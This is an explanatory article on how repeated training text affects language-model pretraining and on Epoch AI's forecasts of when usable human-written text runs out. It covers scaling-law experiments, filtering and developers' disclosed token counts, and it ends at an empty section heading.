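# Repeated training text and forecasts of a data wall in AI pretraining

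## Scaling laws and the experiments on repeated text

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a word or part of a word and averages about 0.8 of an English word. People wrote most of this text, and since 2022 forecasters, chiefly at the research institute Epoch AI, have warned that the supply will run short. The "data wall" is the point at which the supply of unique human-written text limits further scaling of pretraining.

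How soon that point comes depends partly on whether a model gains anything from training on the same text again. One full pass through the training text is called an epoch (not to be confused with the institute), so four epochs over 100 billion unique tokens process 400 billion training tokens. Running out of unique text would slow pretraining at once if repeated tokens were worthless, and not at all if they were as good as new ones. Experiments have found that their value lies in between. Nearly all of these experiments measure pretraining loss, which is a pretrained model's error in predicting text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

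### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the results they fitted a formula:

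L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that no model can eliminate, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), so doubling the model's size on a fixed budget halves the amount of text it can be trained on. The fitted exponents α and β are nearly equal. If they are equal, loss is lowest at (B/A)^(1/α) tokens per parameter, whatever the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) puts α at about 0.35 and B at about 2.85 times A, which gives 20 tokens per parameter. Because this ratio is constant, N and D each grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute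 requires ten times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a compute-optimal run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP needs 21 trillion tokens and one of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP needs 216 trillion.

They tested the law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute on a quarter of the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other groups have since confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. But one of those groups found that better text lowers the ideal number of tokens per parameter.

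The square-root rule explains why growth in compute leads to a shortage of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite growth of about fourfold a year in pretraining compute, against 3% a year in web text. At that pace, the text a compute-optimal run needs doubles every year. Many developers use even more text than the rule prescribes. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they deliberately overtrain small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because such models are cheap to run afterwards. Kim and colleagues put the ratio in current practice as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter.

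Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model for less than one epoch and left repetition to future work, so their scaling law applies only to new text and doesn't predict how well a model will perform if a developer runs out of unique tokens and has to repeat them.

### The 2023 experiments and the effective-data formula

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues compared training on repeated text with training on fresh text. Most large models until then had gone through their text once. Galactica, a science model, had trained for 4.25 epochs and kept improving, but its developers had not compared it with a model trained on fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, on subsets of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. In the central comparison, they held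 model size and the number of training tokens fixed, and therefore compute, and varied only how many of the tokens were unique.

In their best-known result, the largest model's loss after four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens was only 0.5% higher than after one epoch on 178 billion. In separate runs with 4.2 billion parameters, scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly up to about four epochs. The 2025 journal version reports the same main finding.

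A small gap in loss can correspond to a larger gap in data, so the repeated text was good, but not quite as good as the 0.5% suggests. By the coefficients that Muennighoff and colleagues use for C4, a model of this size trained on 178 billion fresh tokens has a loss of about 2.2, of which the data term contributes only 0.16. The model would reach a loss 0.5% higher with roughly a sixth less fresh text.

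To put a number on the value of repetition, the team assumed that each further pass over a token is worth a constant fraction of the pass before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated by an exponential:

D' = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra epochs, so R is 3 for a run of four epochs. D' is the effective data: the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss. It takes the place of D in the Chinchilla law. The constant R* sets how fast repeats lose their value. The fit gave 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the last. (A second formula of the same shape discounts parameters in excess of what the unique text can support.) With R* rounded to 15, the values are these:

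| Epochs | Total worth, in passes of fresh text | Worth of the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
| no limit | 16 | 0 |

Two numbers from this work are widely used and often misread. "Four epochs" is the amount of repetition at which the loss, at equal compute, was still hard to tell from that of fresh text. Repetition still helps beyond that point, and by the formula a fifth epoch is worth about 0.8 of a fresh one. "Sixteen epochs" is R* plus the first pass, the region in which returns fall off steeply. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.5 passes of fresh text, not sixteen. This is easy to confuse because the formula also has a ceiling of about 16, which means that no number of epochs can make a text worth more than about 16 times its length. Epoch AI later used these results to adjust its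 estimate of the usable stock of text.

Muennighoff and colleagues also found that Python code could replace up to half of the training text without lowering scores on language tasks. They estimate that doubling a corpus with code and training on it for four epochs is about as good as having eight times the text.

### Overfitting and the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues

In the formula, effective data grows with every epoch, so the predicted loss can fall or level off but never rise. In practice, loss does rise with enough repetition, because the model overfits, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues removed runs in which extra epochs or parameters had visibly done harm, then fitted R* to the remaining 182. They report that the formula badly underestimates the loss of models harmed in this way, such as those trained for 44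 epochs.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token as if it were new and then add a charge for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P·R·N/U

D now includes the repeats, and P is a constant from the fit. The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and with the number of parameters per unique token, so it is largest for a large model trained on a small text. On the team's own multi-epoch runs, the formula with this one extra constant accounts for 95% of the variation in loss, against 58% for the effective-data formula. On the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, the figures are 94% and 87%. A version with four constants fits better still, and in it the penalty grows faster than the number of epochs.

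Predicting the best setup for a new run is a stronger test of a scaling law than fitting past runs, so the team trained models at each law's predicted optimum. In one case, they had 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP of compute. The Chinchilla law's optimum, with repeated tokens counted as new, was 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and the resulting model had a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 20.4. The optimum under the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues was 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. Under the four-constant version of the new law, it was 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, which gave 17.7.

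This reverses the earlier advice, which was to put extra compute into epochs faster than into parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the single-epoch constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues had derived from data points of Hoffmann and colleagues rather than from their own runs. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch models. Refitting them raises the figure to 99%, and the old formula then also favours larger models and fewer epochs. The value of 15 for R* depends on these constants because it comes from the same fit, but the finding that repeating text for a few epochs does little harm rests on a direct comparison of runs and is unaffected.

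The penalty also depends on weight decay, a standard technique that pulls the parameters towards zero at every step and so discourages memorisation. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, but strong weight decay makes the loss worse when training for a single epoch. On 250 million unique tokens, it began to help at around 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and at 10^19 FLOP it lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

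### Measuring the value of a repeat directly

Both laws infer the value of a repeated token from a curve fitted to many runs. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured it instead. For each model size, they trained a series of single-epoch models on increasing amounts of text and used the results to find how much fresh text gives the same loss as a given repeated run. Their main grid covers models of 23 to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs.

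A token in the second epoch turned out to be worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one at every budget they tried. After that the value depends on the budget. The average repeated token falls to half the value of a fresh one after about

2.7·(D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, repeats included. That works out at about five epochs near the compute-optimal ratio of 20 and about ten at a ratio of 300. Overtrained models can therefore repeat their text more often before the repeats lose their value, which matters because overtraining is common. (The ratio of 2,000 that Kim and colleagues mention lies well outside the measured range.)

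These numbers imply much less benefit from repetition than the 2023 formula, under which the average repeat keeps half its value until about the 25th epoch. The comparison is not quite fair, because Muennighoff and colleagues attribute part of the damage to excess parameters rather than to the data. Chai and Xiong also used no weight decay, so their thresholds might rise with better training settings. Still, a single constant for all models now looks untenable.

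Chai and Xiong also explain why studies had disagreed about model size. In their data, the harm from repeating text, compared with using fresh text at equal compute, follows almost the same ratio that Lovelace and colleagues use, R·N/U. If the model grows while the amount of unique text stays the same, the ratio rises and the best number of epochs falls. On one billion unique tokens, it fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number hardly changes if unique text grows along with the model, and on web text it stays near four. Code can be repeated less than prose, and repeating each portion several times in a row is far worse than using it once per epoch.

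### Mixture-of-experts models

All the runs described so far used dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks and so have far more parameters than they use for any one token. This saves compute on fresh text, but Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that repetition harms mixtures of experts more than dense models. With 80 million active parameters, dense models could repeat their text 8 times with little harm, while mixtures of experts got worse from 4 repetitions on and had fallen behind the dense models by 32.

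How fast a model overfits depends on its total number of parameters, not the number in use. This agrees with the ratio N/U, provided that N counts all the experts. Strong regularization (techniques against overfitting) helped, here by randomly masking parts of the model's internal signals. With it, mixtures of experts beat dense models again even beyond 64 repetitions, though no method matched training on fresh text.

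### How far better training stretches the text

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go if text is scarce and compute is unlimited. Their baseline was a conventional recipe on 200 million tokens, with the number of epochs and the model size already tuned, so any improvement on it goes beyond what repetition alone can achieve. Weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength let them keep enlarging the model without overfitting. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

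They estimate by extrapolation that, with infinitely large models, strong weight decay alone would be equivalent to having 2.3 times as much data, and combining it with ensembling would be equivalent to having 5.2 times as much. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much. A developer would not have to run the whole ensemble after training, because a single small model trained partly on the output of an eight-member ensemble kept 83% of the gain from ensembling.

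In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models also predict text from inputs with some tokens blanked out. They estimated that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data, on top of the gain from strong weight decay. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) re-examined the recipe of Lovelace and colleagues, which keeps settings such as weight decay the same for every model size. On 100 million tokens, the best loss this recipe could reach stopped improving at around 10^19 FLOP and then got worse. When they tuned the settings to each model size and number of epochs and used ensembling, the loss kept falling as compute grew, and perplexity ended 14% lower. The point at which more compute stops helping therefore depends largely on the training recipe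 rather than on the text.

These gains require a great deal of compute. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens has seven parameters per token, while under the Chinchilla rule it would have one parameter for every twenty tokens. At seven parameters per token, a model trained on 10 trillion unique tokens would have 70 trillion parameters. Kim and colleagues expect the gain in data efficiency to persist on larger corpora, but they base this on four corpus sizes, the largest of which is 1.6 billion tokens.

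### The distance to the frontier

The same reservation applies to every experiment here. The fresh-text run behind the "four epochs" result used 178 billion unique tokens. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to models of at most 1 billion parameters and 6 billion unique tokens, and the largest mixture of experts that Jha and colleagues trained had 8.5 billion parameters in total. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many as in the largest comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues.

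Yan and colleagues offer some reason to expect that repetition works better at that scale. For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, they proved that the number of epochs that are nearly as good as fresh data grows with the size of the dataset. They saw the same trend in language-model runs with up to 200 billion repeated tokens, where the saturation point rose in line with the logarithm of the dataset size. If this trend continues, an R* of 15 is too low for a corpus of trillions of tokens. But their proof for the basic case assumes a constant learning rate, and developers normally lower the rate during training, which may remove the advantage of larger datasets. Frontier models also have many more parameters, and Chai and Xiong found that a larger corpus allows little extra repetition when the model grows in step with it.

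## Epoch AI's forecasts of 2022 and 2024

Epoch AI has twice forecast when language models will have used all the suitable human-written text. The median date moved from 2024 in the first forecast to 2028 in the second, and repeated training on the same text accounts for part of the change. Epoch AI defines exhaustion, or full use, as the point at which the largest training set is as big as the whole stock of suitable text. The text remains available after that point, and any number of developers can train on the same page.

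### The 2022 forecast

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compared how fast training sets and the stock of available text were growing. They estimated the stock of high-quality text separately because developers mostly trained on it. They counted text as high quality if it had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for a scientific paper or upvotes for a web page.

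In 2022, Epoch AI estimated the stock of high-quality text by first adding up digitized books, scientific papers and public code, which came to a few trillion words. Such sources made up 30 to 50% of the well-known training sets of the time, and Epoch assumed they would make up the same share of a training set that contained all of them. That gave 9 trillion words (90% interval 4.6 to 17 trillion), or about 11 trillion tokens. The method therefore limited the estimate of usable web text to roughly one to two times the amount of books, papers and code, however much web text there was. Epoch's estimate for text of any quality, including social media posts and recorded speech, was far larger and less certain, with a median of 740 trillion words and an interval from 69 trillion to 71 quadrillion.

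The largest training sets held about 2 trillion words in October 2022 and had been doubling every 16 months. Epoch AI projected their future size both by extending this trend and by calculating how much text would be optimal under the Chinchilla law as compute grew. For high-quality text, the trend gave a median exhaustion date of mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025, and the compute-based projection gave early 2024. For text of any quality, the medians were 2032 and 2040, respectively.

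Later accounts give different dates for this forecast. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that the earlier paper had predicted full use of high-quality text by 2024, which is the median. O'Brien (2024), in the Associated Press report *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*, described it as a "2026 cutoff". That date comes from the statement in the paper's abstract that exhaustion was likely "before 2026", and it corresponds to the late end of the interval. The headline date of the 2024 forecast is also a median, so it should be compared with the earlier median of 2024.

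The 2022 version made no allowance for repetition. Villalobos and colleagues defined the size of a dataset as its number of unique data points, which for language meant words, and compared it with a plain count of the words in existence. In an accompanying post, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), they said their forecast relied on an "unrealistic" assumption that trends would stay unchanged and data efficiency would see no major gains. They put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%, based on a poll of some of Epoch AI's staff.

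In April 2024, Stanford University's AI Index Report warned, based on Epoch AI's earlier results, that developers could run out of text within months. By then, Epoch AI was preparing a new paper and expected public text to last another five or six years, as Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* reported.

### The supply of text in the 2024 model

In June 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published a new paper, *Position*, which started its estimate of the supply from the size of the web instead of from curated collections. The estimate has four steps.

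The first is the number of web pages that search engines index. Google doesn't publish this number, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from word frequencies. If a word occurs in 1% of a representative sample of pages and Google reports 2 billion results for it, the index should hold about 200 billion pages. Using 100 words of different frequencies, their median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has only 75 billion distinct addresses.

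Next they converted pages to tokens. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so a page has about 1,750 tokens. Multiplying this by the central estimate of the number of pages gives about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's figure is higher, at 510 trillion (95% interval 130 to 2,100 trillion), presumably because the range for the number of pages is skewed upwards.

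Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise of little use. The team judged that developers could train on 10 to 40% of the total without a significant loss in performance.

The last step accounts for training on the same text repeatedly. Villalobos and colleagues read the experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues as allowing repetition to multiply the effective amount of text by 3 to 15, then lowered the upper end to 5. (Epoch AI's own summary of the paper gives 2 to 5.) They call the result the effective stock and estimate it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Using the middle of each range, a fifth of the text and a fourfold gain, would give about 400 trillion, a small difference given the width of the interval.

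The reduction for quality and the gain from repetition almost cancel out, so the effective stock is about as large as the whole indexed web read once. The estimate of the web's size had not doubled since 2022, when the team estimated that indexed websites held 220 trillion words, or about 280 trillion tokens. Most of the increase from 11 trillion to 300 trillion tokens therefore came from different assumptions about which text a developer can use and how often.

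The stock leaves out private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that adding them could bring the raw total to 3 quadrillion. But training on this text would be a grave violation of users' privacy, it is probably of lower quality, and competing companies each control part of it. The team calculates that even if one developer could use all of it, the stock would run out only about a year and a half later.

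### Demand, dates and overtraining

As in 2022, the model combines two projections of demand. One extends the historical growth of training sets, which the 2024 paper puts at 2.4 times a year. The other starts from compute (C), from which the Chinchilla rule gives the number of tokens that a compute-optimal run needs:

D = √(20C/6)

On this projection the demand for text doubles every year, somewhat more slowly than the historical trend.

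According to Epoch AI, there is enough text for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a level it expected developers to reach in 2028. The formula gives 410 trillion tokens for such a run, more than the effective stock of 300 trillion. Growth of the web probably explains the difference, because the stock in the model can grow by up to 10% a year. At 7%, the rate Epoch AI uses elsewhere, 300 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to about 390 trillion in 2028.

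The combined projection has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. This assumes that developers train compute-optimally. Developers who overtrain use a smaller model and more text for the same compute, so they reach the limit earlier. Villalobos and colleagues modelled developers as choosing the degree of overtraining that maximises profit, since a smaller model costs less to run and can attract more demand at a lower price. The best degree depends on how strongly customers respond to price and quality, which nobody knows well. Under different assumptions it was close to none, fivefold or about a hundredfold. Fivefold overtraining moves the date to 2027 and hundredfold to 2025.

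These shifts look small because the factors refer to tokens per parameter, and for a fixed amount of compute, the text needed grows only with the square root of that ratio. Fivefold overtraining therefore takes 2.2 times as much text, and hundredfold overtraining takes 10 times as much. The paper's example is Llama 3, a 2024 Meta model with 70 billion parameters that was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio.

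News coverage has blurred the distinction between overtraining and repetition. O'Brien attributes the later date partly to researchers' ability to "overtrain" on the same sources several times. Epoch AI calls this repetition, which delays the exhaustion of training data, and uses "overtraining" for a different practice that exhausts the data sooner.

### How much repetition moves the date

When demand grows exponentially, multiplying the stock by some factor delays exhaustion by the logarithm of that factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Each assumption's effect on the date can therefore be calculated separately. The table gives these effects in years for both of the model's growth rates.

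| Assumption | Change in stock or demand | Demand growing 2.4-fold a year | Demand doubling each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, as in the 2024 model | stock × 3 to 5 | 1.3 to 1.8 later | 1.6 to 2.3 later |
| Repetition without the cap | stock × 15 | 3.1 later | 3.9 later |
| Counting filtered web text as high quality | stock × 5 | 1.8 later | 2.3 later |
| Fivefold overtraining | demand × 2.2 | 0.9 earlier | 1.2 earlier |
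| Hundredfold overtraining | demand × 10 | 2.6 earlier | 3.3 earlier |

Repetition thus accounts for less than half of the four-year change between the forecasts at the historical growth rate. The reclassification of web text accounts for at least as much. Epoch AI attributes a fivefold increase in the stock to this reclassification, citing a 2023 finding that carefully filtered web pages can make better training text than curated collections. That finding removed the reason for tying the amount of web text to the amount of books and papers.

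Overtraining can cancel the gain from repetition. A model trained at Llama 3's ratio of text to parameters needs 3.3 times as much text as a compute-optimal one, which brings the data wall 1.4 years closer at the historical growth rate. A forecast that includes repetition but assumes compute-optimal training therefore puts the wall too late for developers who follow Meta's practice. They may be able to recover some of that time, since Chai and Xiong found that overtrained models can repeat their text more often.

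Uncertainty about the amount of text on the web affects the forecast date more than any plausible assumption about repetition. The 95% interval for the raw number of tokens spans a factor of 16, which corresponds to a difference of 3.2 years.

### The cap on repetition and the count of unique text

The upper limit of 5 on the gain from repetition is a cautious judgement rather than a result derived from the experiments. Under the effective-data formula, a threefold gain takes about three epochs and a fivefold gain just under six. A fifteenfold gain would take about forty, at which point overfitting can do real harm.

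Newer measurements broadly support the range. The measurements of Chai and Xiong imply that five epochs are worth about three passes of fresh text near the compute-optimal ratio, and that ten epochs are worth five to six at 300 tokens per parameter. But their models were small and dense, and mixtures of experts seem to tolerate less repetition. If the gain for a large mixture of experts were only 2, text would run out about half a year to a year earlier than with a gain of 3 to 4.

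A less obvious problem is that the 2024 paper, like its predecessor, defines dataset size without repeats but compares it with an effective stock that includes them. If only a fifth of 510 trillion tokens is good enough to use, a dataset measured in unique tokens can never reach 300 trillion. The projection makes sense only if the demand curve counts training tokens, including repeats.

This changes the forecast dates very little, because the historical trend comes mostly from models trained on their text about once, for which unique tokens and training tokens are nearly the same. The D in the compute-based projection is also a number of training tokens. But it does change what the dates mean. If repetition adds 1.3 to 1.8 years, then under the forecasting model's median assumptions the largest training runs will have used every suitable unique token in 2026 or 2027. The 2028 date marks when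 they will also have used up most of the benefit of repeating those tokens.

### Whether developers need to filter

The quality cut removes 60 to 90% of the web, so it affects the stock even more than repetition does. Excluding that text assumes it has no value. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested that assumption by training models on unfiltered and filtered versions of the same web text.

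The researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, collected before 2023. They applied five filters to the smallest sample. A filter that removes pages with few common English words kept 50% of the tokens, one that removes repetitive pages kept 45%, and one that selects English pages kept 28%. The full set of rules behind RefinedWeb, a widely used web corpus, kept 13%. DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier, kept 2%. The researchers trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for more and more steps, repeating the text as needed, and tuned weight decay to limit overfitting. They judged the models by their average loss on three other collections of text, two of which consist of educational or synthetic material.

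The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when compute was low. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign that it would do better on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion training tokens. Because the strictest filter had left very little text, Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

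Repetition helps to explain the result. A strict filter leaves little text, so a model with plenty of compute has to train on it many times. At some point, another pass over good text helps less than a first pass over bad text. Larger models also seem better at keeping the bad text from interfering with the good. Mohri and colleagues also tested adding documents with their words shuffled, which still show which words occur together. Models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the shuffled documents.

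But the compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the amount of text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text outperformed text passed through the RefinedWeb filter after about one epoch over the 670-million-token sample, three epochs over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer epochs. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated the compute needed for the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, by fixing the ratio of tokens to parameters at 600 and by fixing the number of epochs at four. Both gave about 10^30 FLOP. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

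In Epoch AI's forecast, the filtered stock runs out in 2028, at 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The crossing point is 20 times higher, so filtering would still be better than not filtering in 2028, and the forecast date would not change. The rejected text could, however, be used later for larger runs. Using all of it would multiply the unique text by 2.5 to 10. At the historical growth rate, this would delay the shortage by 1.0 to 2.6 years if the rejected text were as good as the rest, which it is not. Looser filters might become worthwhile earlier than no filter at all.

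The extrapolation spans a 24,000-fold increase in text, and the experiments used only dense models. The full web also contains a larger share of duplicates than a small sample does, and more recent crawls contain more AI-generated pages. The projected 10^30 FLOP is therefore a rough estimate. The small-scale result still shows that the usable share of the web depends on model size and available compute, whereas Epoch AI's 2024 forecast uses a fixed, though uncertain, fraction.

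### Later estimates by Epoch AI

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* used a simplified version of the June forecast's calculation. It put the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates. It then divided this by five to account for quality and multiplied it by five to account for repetition, which left the total unchanged, at over 30 times the largest known training set of about 15 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, 30 times the text supports about 900 times the compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, developers would reach this "data wall" in about five years, or around 2029. Repetition has a somewhat larger role in this estimate. Without it, the text would support one twenty-fifth as much compute, and developers would reach the wall 2.3 years sooner.

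Epoch AI also extended the stock to images and video. It valued each image or second of video at about 22 tokens of text, which added some 400 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in every factor, it estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens would be available by 2030, enough for runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The top of that range depends on generous assumptions, including that training for ten epochs increases effective data tenfold. A tenfold gain is twice the limit in the June paper, and even the effective-data formula gives only a 7.8-fold gain for ten epochs. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it is unclear whether images and video improve a model's command of language as much as text does.

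In a note to the same report, Epoch AI writes that mixture-of-experts models could exhaust the stock sooner because they process more text with a given amount of compute. If their text needs follow the Chinchilla rule, they would exhaust it with at most a tenth of the compute, or about 1.7 years earlier if compute grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI left this out of its estimate because the scaling laws for such models were poorly understood.

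Epoch AI does not appear to have revised its forecast since. Its *AI scaling* page showed no new estimate of the text stock among the reports from April to November 2026, which mostly concern chips, data centres and the cost of running models.

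## What developers disclose about their training text

Epoch AI's forecasts assume that the largest training sets keep growing at close to their historical rate. Developers who release a model's weights for download often report how many tokens they trained it on, so readers can check part of that assumption. The companies with the most capable models publish much less about their text, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released records of their pretraining loss, which provide some indirect evidence.

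### Token counts of open-weight models

The table lists counts that developers gave in technical reports, model cards and announcements. The last column shows the forecast's demand line, which starts at 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and grows 2.4-fold a year.

| Model (developer) | Released | Training tokens, trillions | Demand line, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX (Databricks) | March 2024 | 12 | 10 |
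| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 14.8 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 22, including images and video | 24 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 40, including images and video | 24 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 | 24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 15.5 | 24 |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | July 2025 | 23 | 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | December 2025 | 25 | 24 |
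| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 28.5 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 32 | 58 |

Counts of training tokens include any repeats. In its 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model, Meta listed the number of epochs for each source: about 1.1 for its main set of web pages, 2.45 for Wikipedia and 2.23 for books. Readers can use these figures to work out the number of unique tokens. Newer reports tend to be vaguer. For GLM-4.5, Z.ai sorted web pages by quality, discarded the worst and repeated the best for a little over three epochs. Meta gave mathematical text extra weight in Llama 3 but did not say how many times the model was trained on it. For Llama 4, Meta described a data mixture of "more than 30 trillion tokens", yet it trained Scout on about 40 trillion. Scout may therefore have been trained on some of its data twice, but 30 trillion is only a lower bound on the size of the mixture.

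Synthetic text makes the counts even harder to interpret. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write "trillions" of Qwen3's tokens as textbooks, questions and answers, and code. Moonshot AI used a model to rewrite factual and mathematical text for Kimi K2, rewriting each factual source at most twice. A rewritten page counts as new tokens but contains little new information, so it falls somewhere between repeated and new text.

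The largest disclosed counts kept pace with the demand line in 2024 and 2025. The count rose 2.4-fold from Llama 3 to Qwen3, in about a year. The two models from 2026 fall well short of the line, and DeepSeek-V4 used only a little over half the projected amount. DeepSeek's count grew about 1.8-fold a year between its two models, slower than the historical trend. However, both 2026 models appeared in the first four months of the year. The demand line also describes the largest training set in the world, which may well belong to a company that discloses nothing.

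Even a real shortfall would not show that text is scarce. The amount of text a developer wants depends on its compute, and 58 trillion tokens is the compute-optimal amount for a run of about 10^27 FLOP. Few developers of open-weight models can afford a run that large. A developer may also prefer to use compute for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Better filtering also reduces the number of tokens needed for a given result. 32 trillion tokens is only about a third of the roughly 100 trillion unique tokens left in Epoch AI's estimate of the indexed web after filtering for quality.

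A developer short of good text could keep its token count on the trend by training for more epochs or adding synthetic text, so the high token counts of 2025 are weak evidence that fresh text was plentiful.

### What closed laboratories withhold

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons not to disclose the model's size, its training compute or how it built the dataset. Epoch AI estimates the compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The number of training tokens also depends on the model's size, but at the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, a run with that much compute would use about 8 trillion tokens.

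The newsletter SemiAnalysis reported a higher count for GPT-4, 13 trillion tokens, in July 2023. It said this total included repeats, with two epochs over ordinary text and four over code. OpenAI has not confirmed the report. If it is right, GPT-4's unique text was between 3 and 6.5 trillion tokens, depending on the share of code, and a frontier model was already repeating all of its text in 2022.

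OpenAI disclosed little more about the text behind its own open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the dataset as text-only, with "trillions of tokens" and a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Its pretraining section doesn't give an exact token count or the number of epochs. It does give the larger model's computing time (2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips) and the number of parameters it uses for each token (5.1 billion).

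The model's size and computing time allow a rough estimate of how many tokens it processed in training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but training runs achieve only part of that. If OpenAI achieved 10 to 40%, the model processed roughly 25 to 100 trillion tokens, or fewer if the computing time includes later stages of training. The estimate spans a factor of four even with both figures public, and it doesn't separate unique tokens from repeats.

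In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less. A compute-optimal run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, less than a third of the demand the forecast projected for 2026. Fivefold overtraining would raise this to about 41 trillion. Anthropic could thus have built leading models in 2026 with less text than the forecast projected, although the compute bound doesn't establish how much text it used.

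### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

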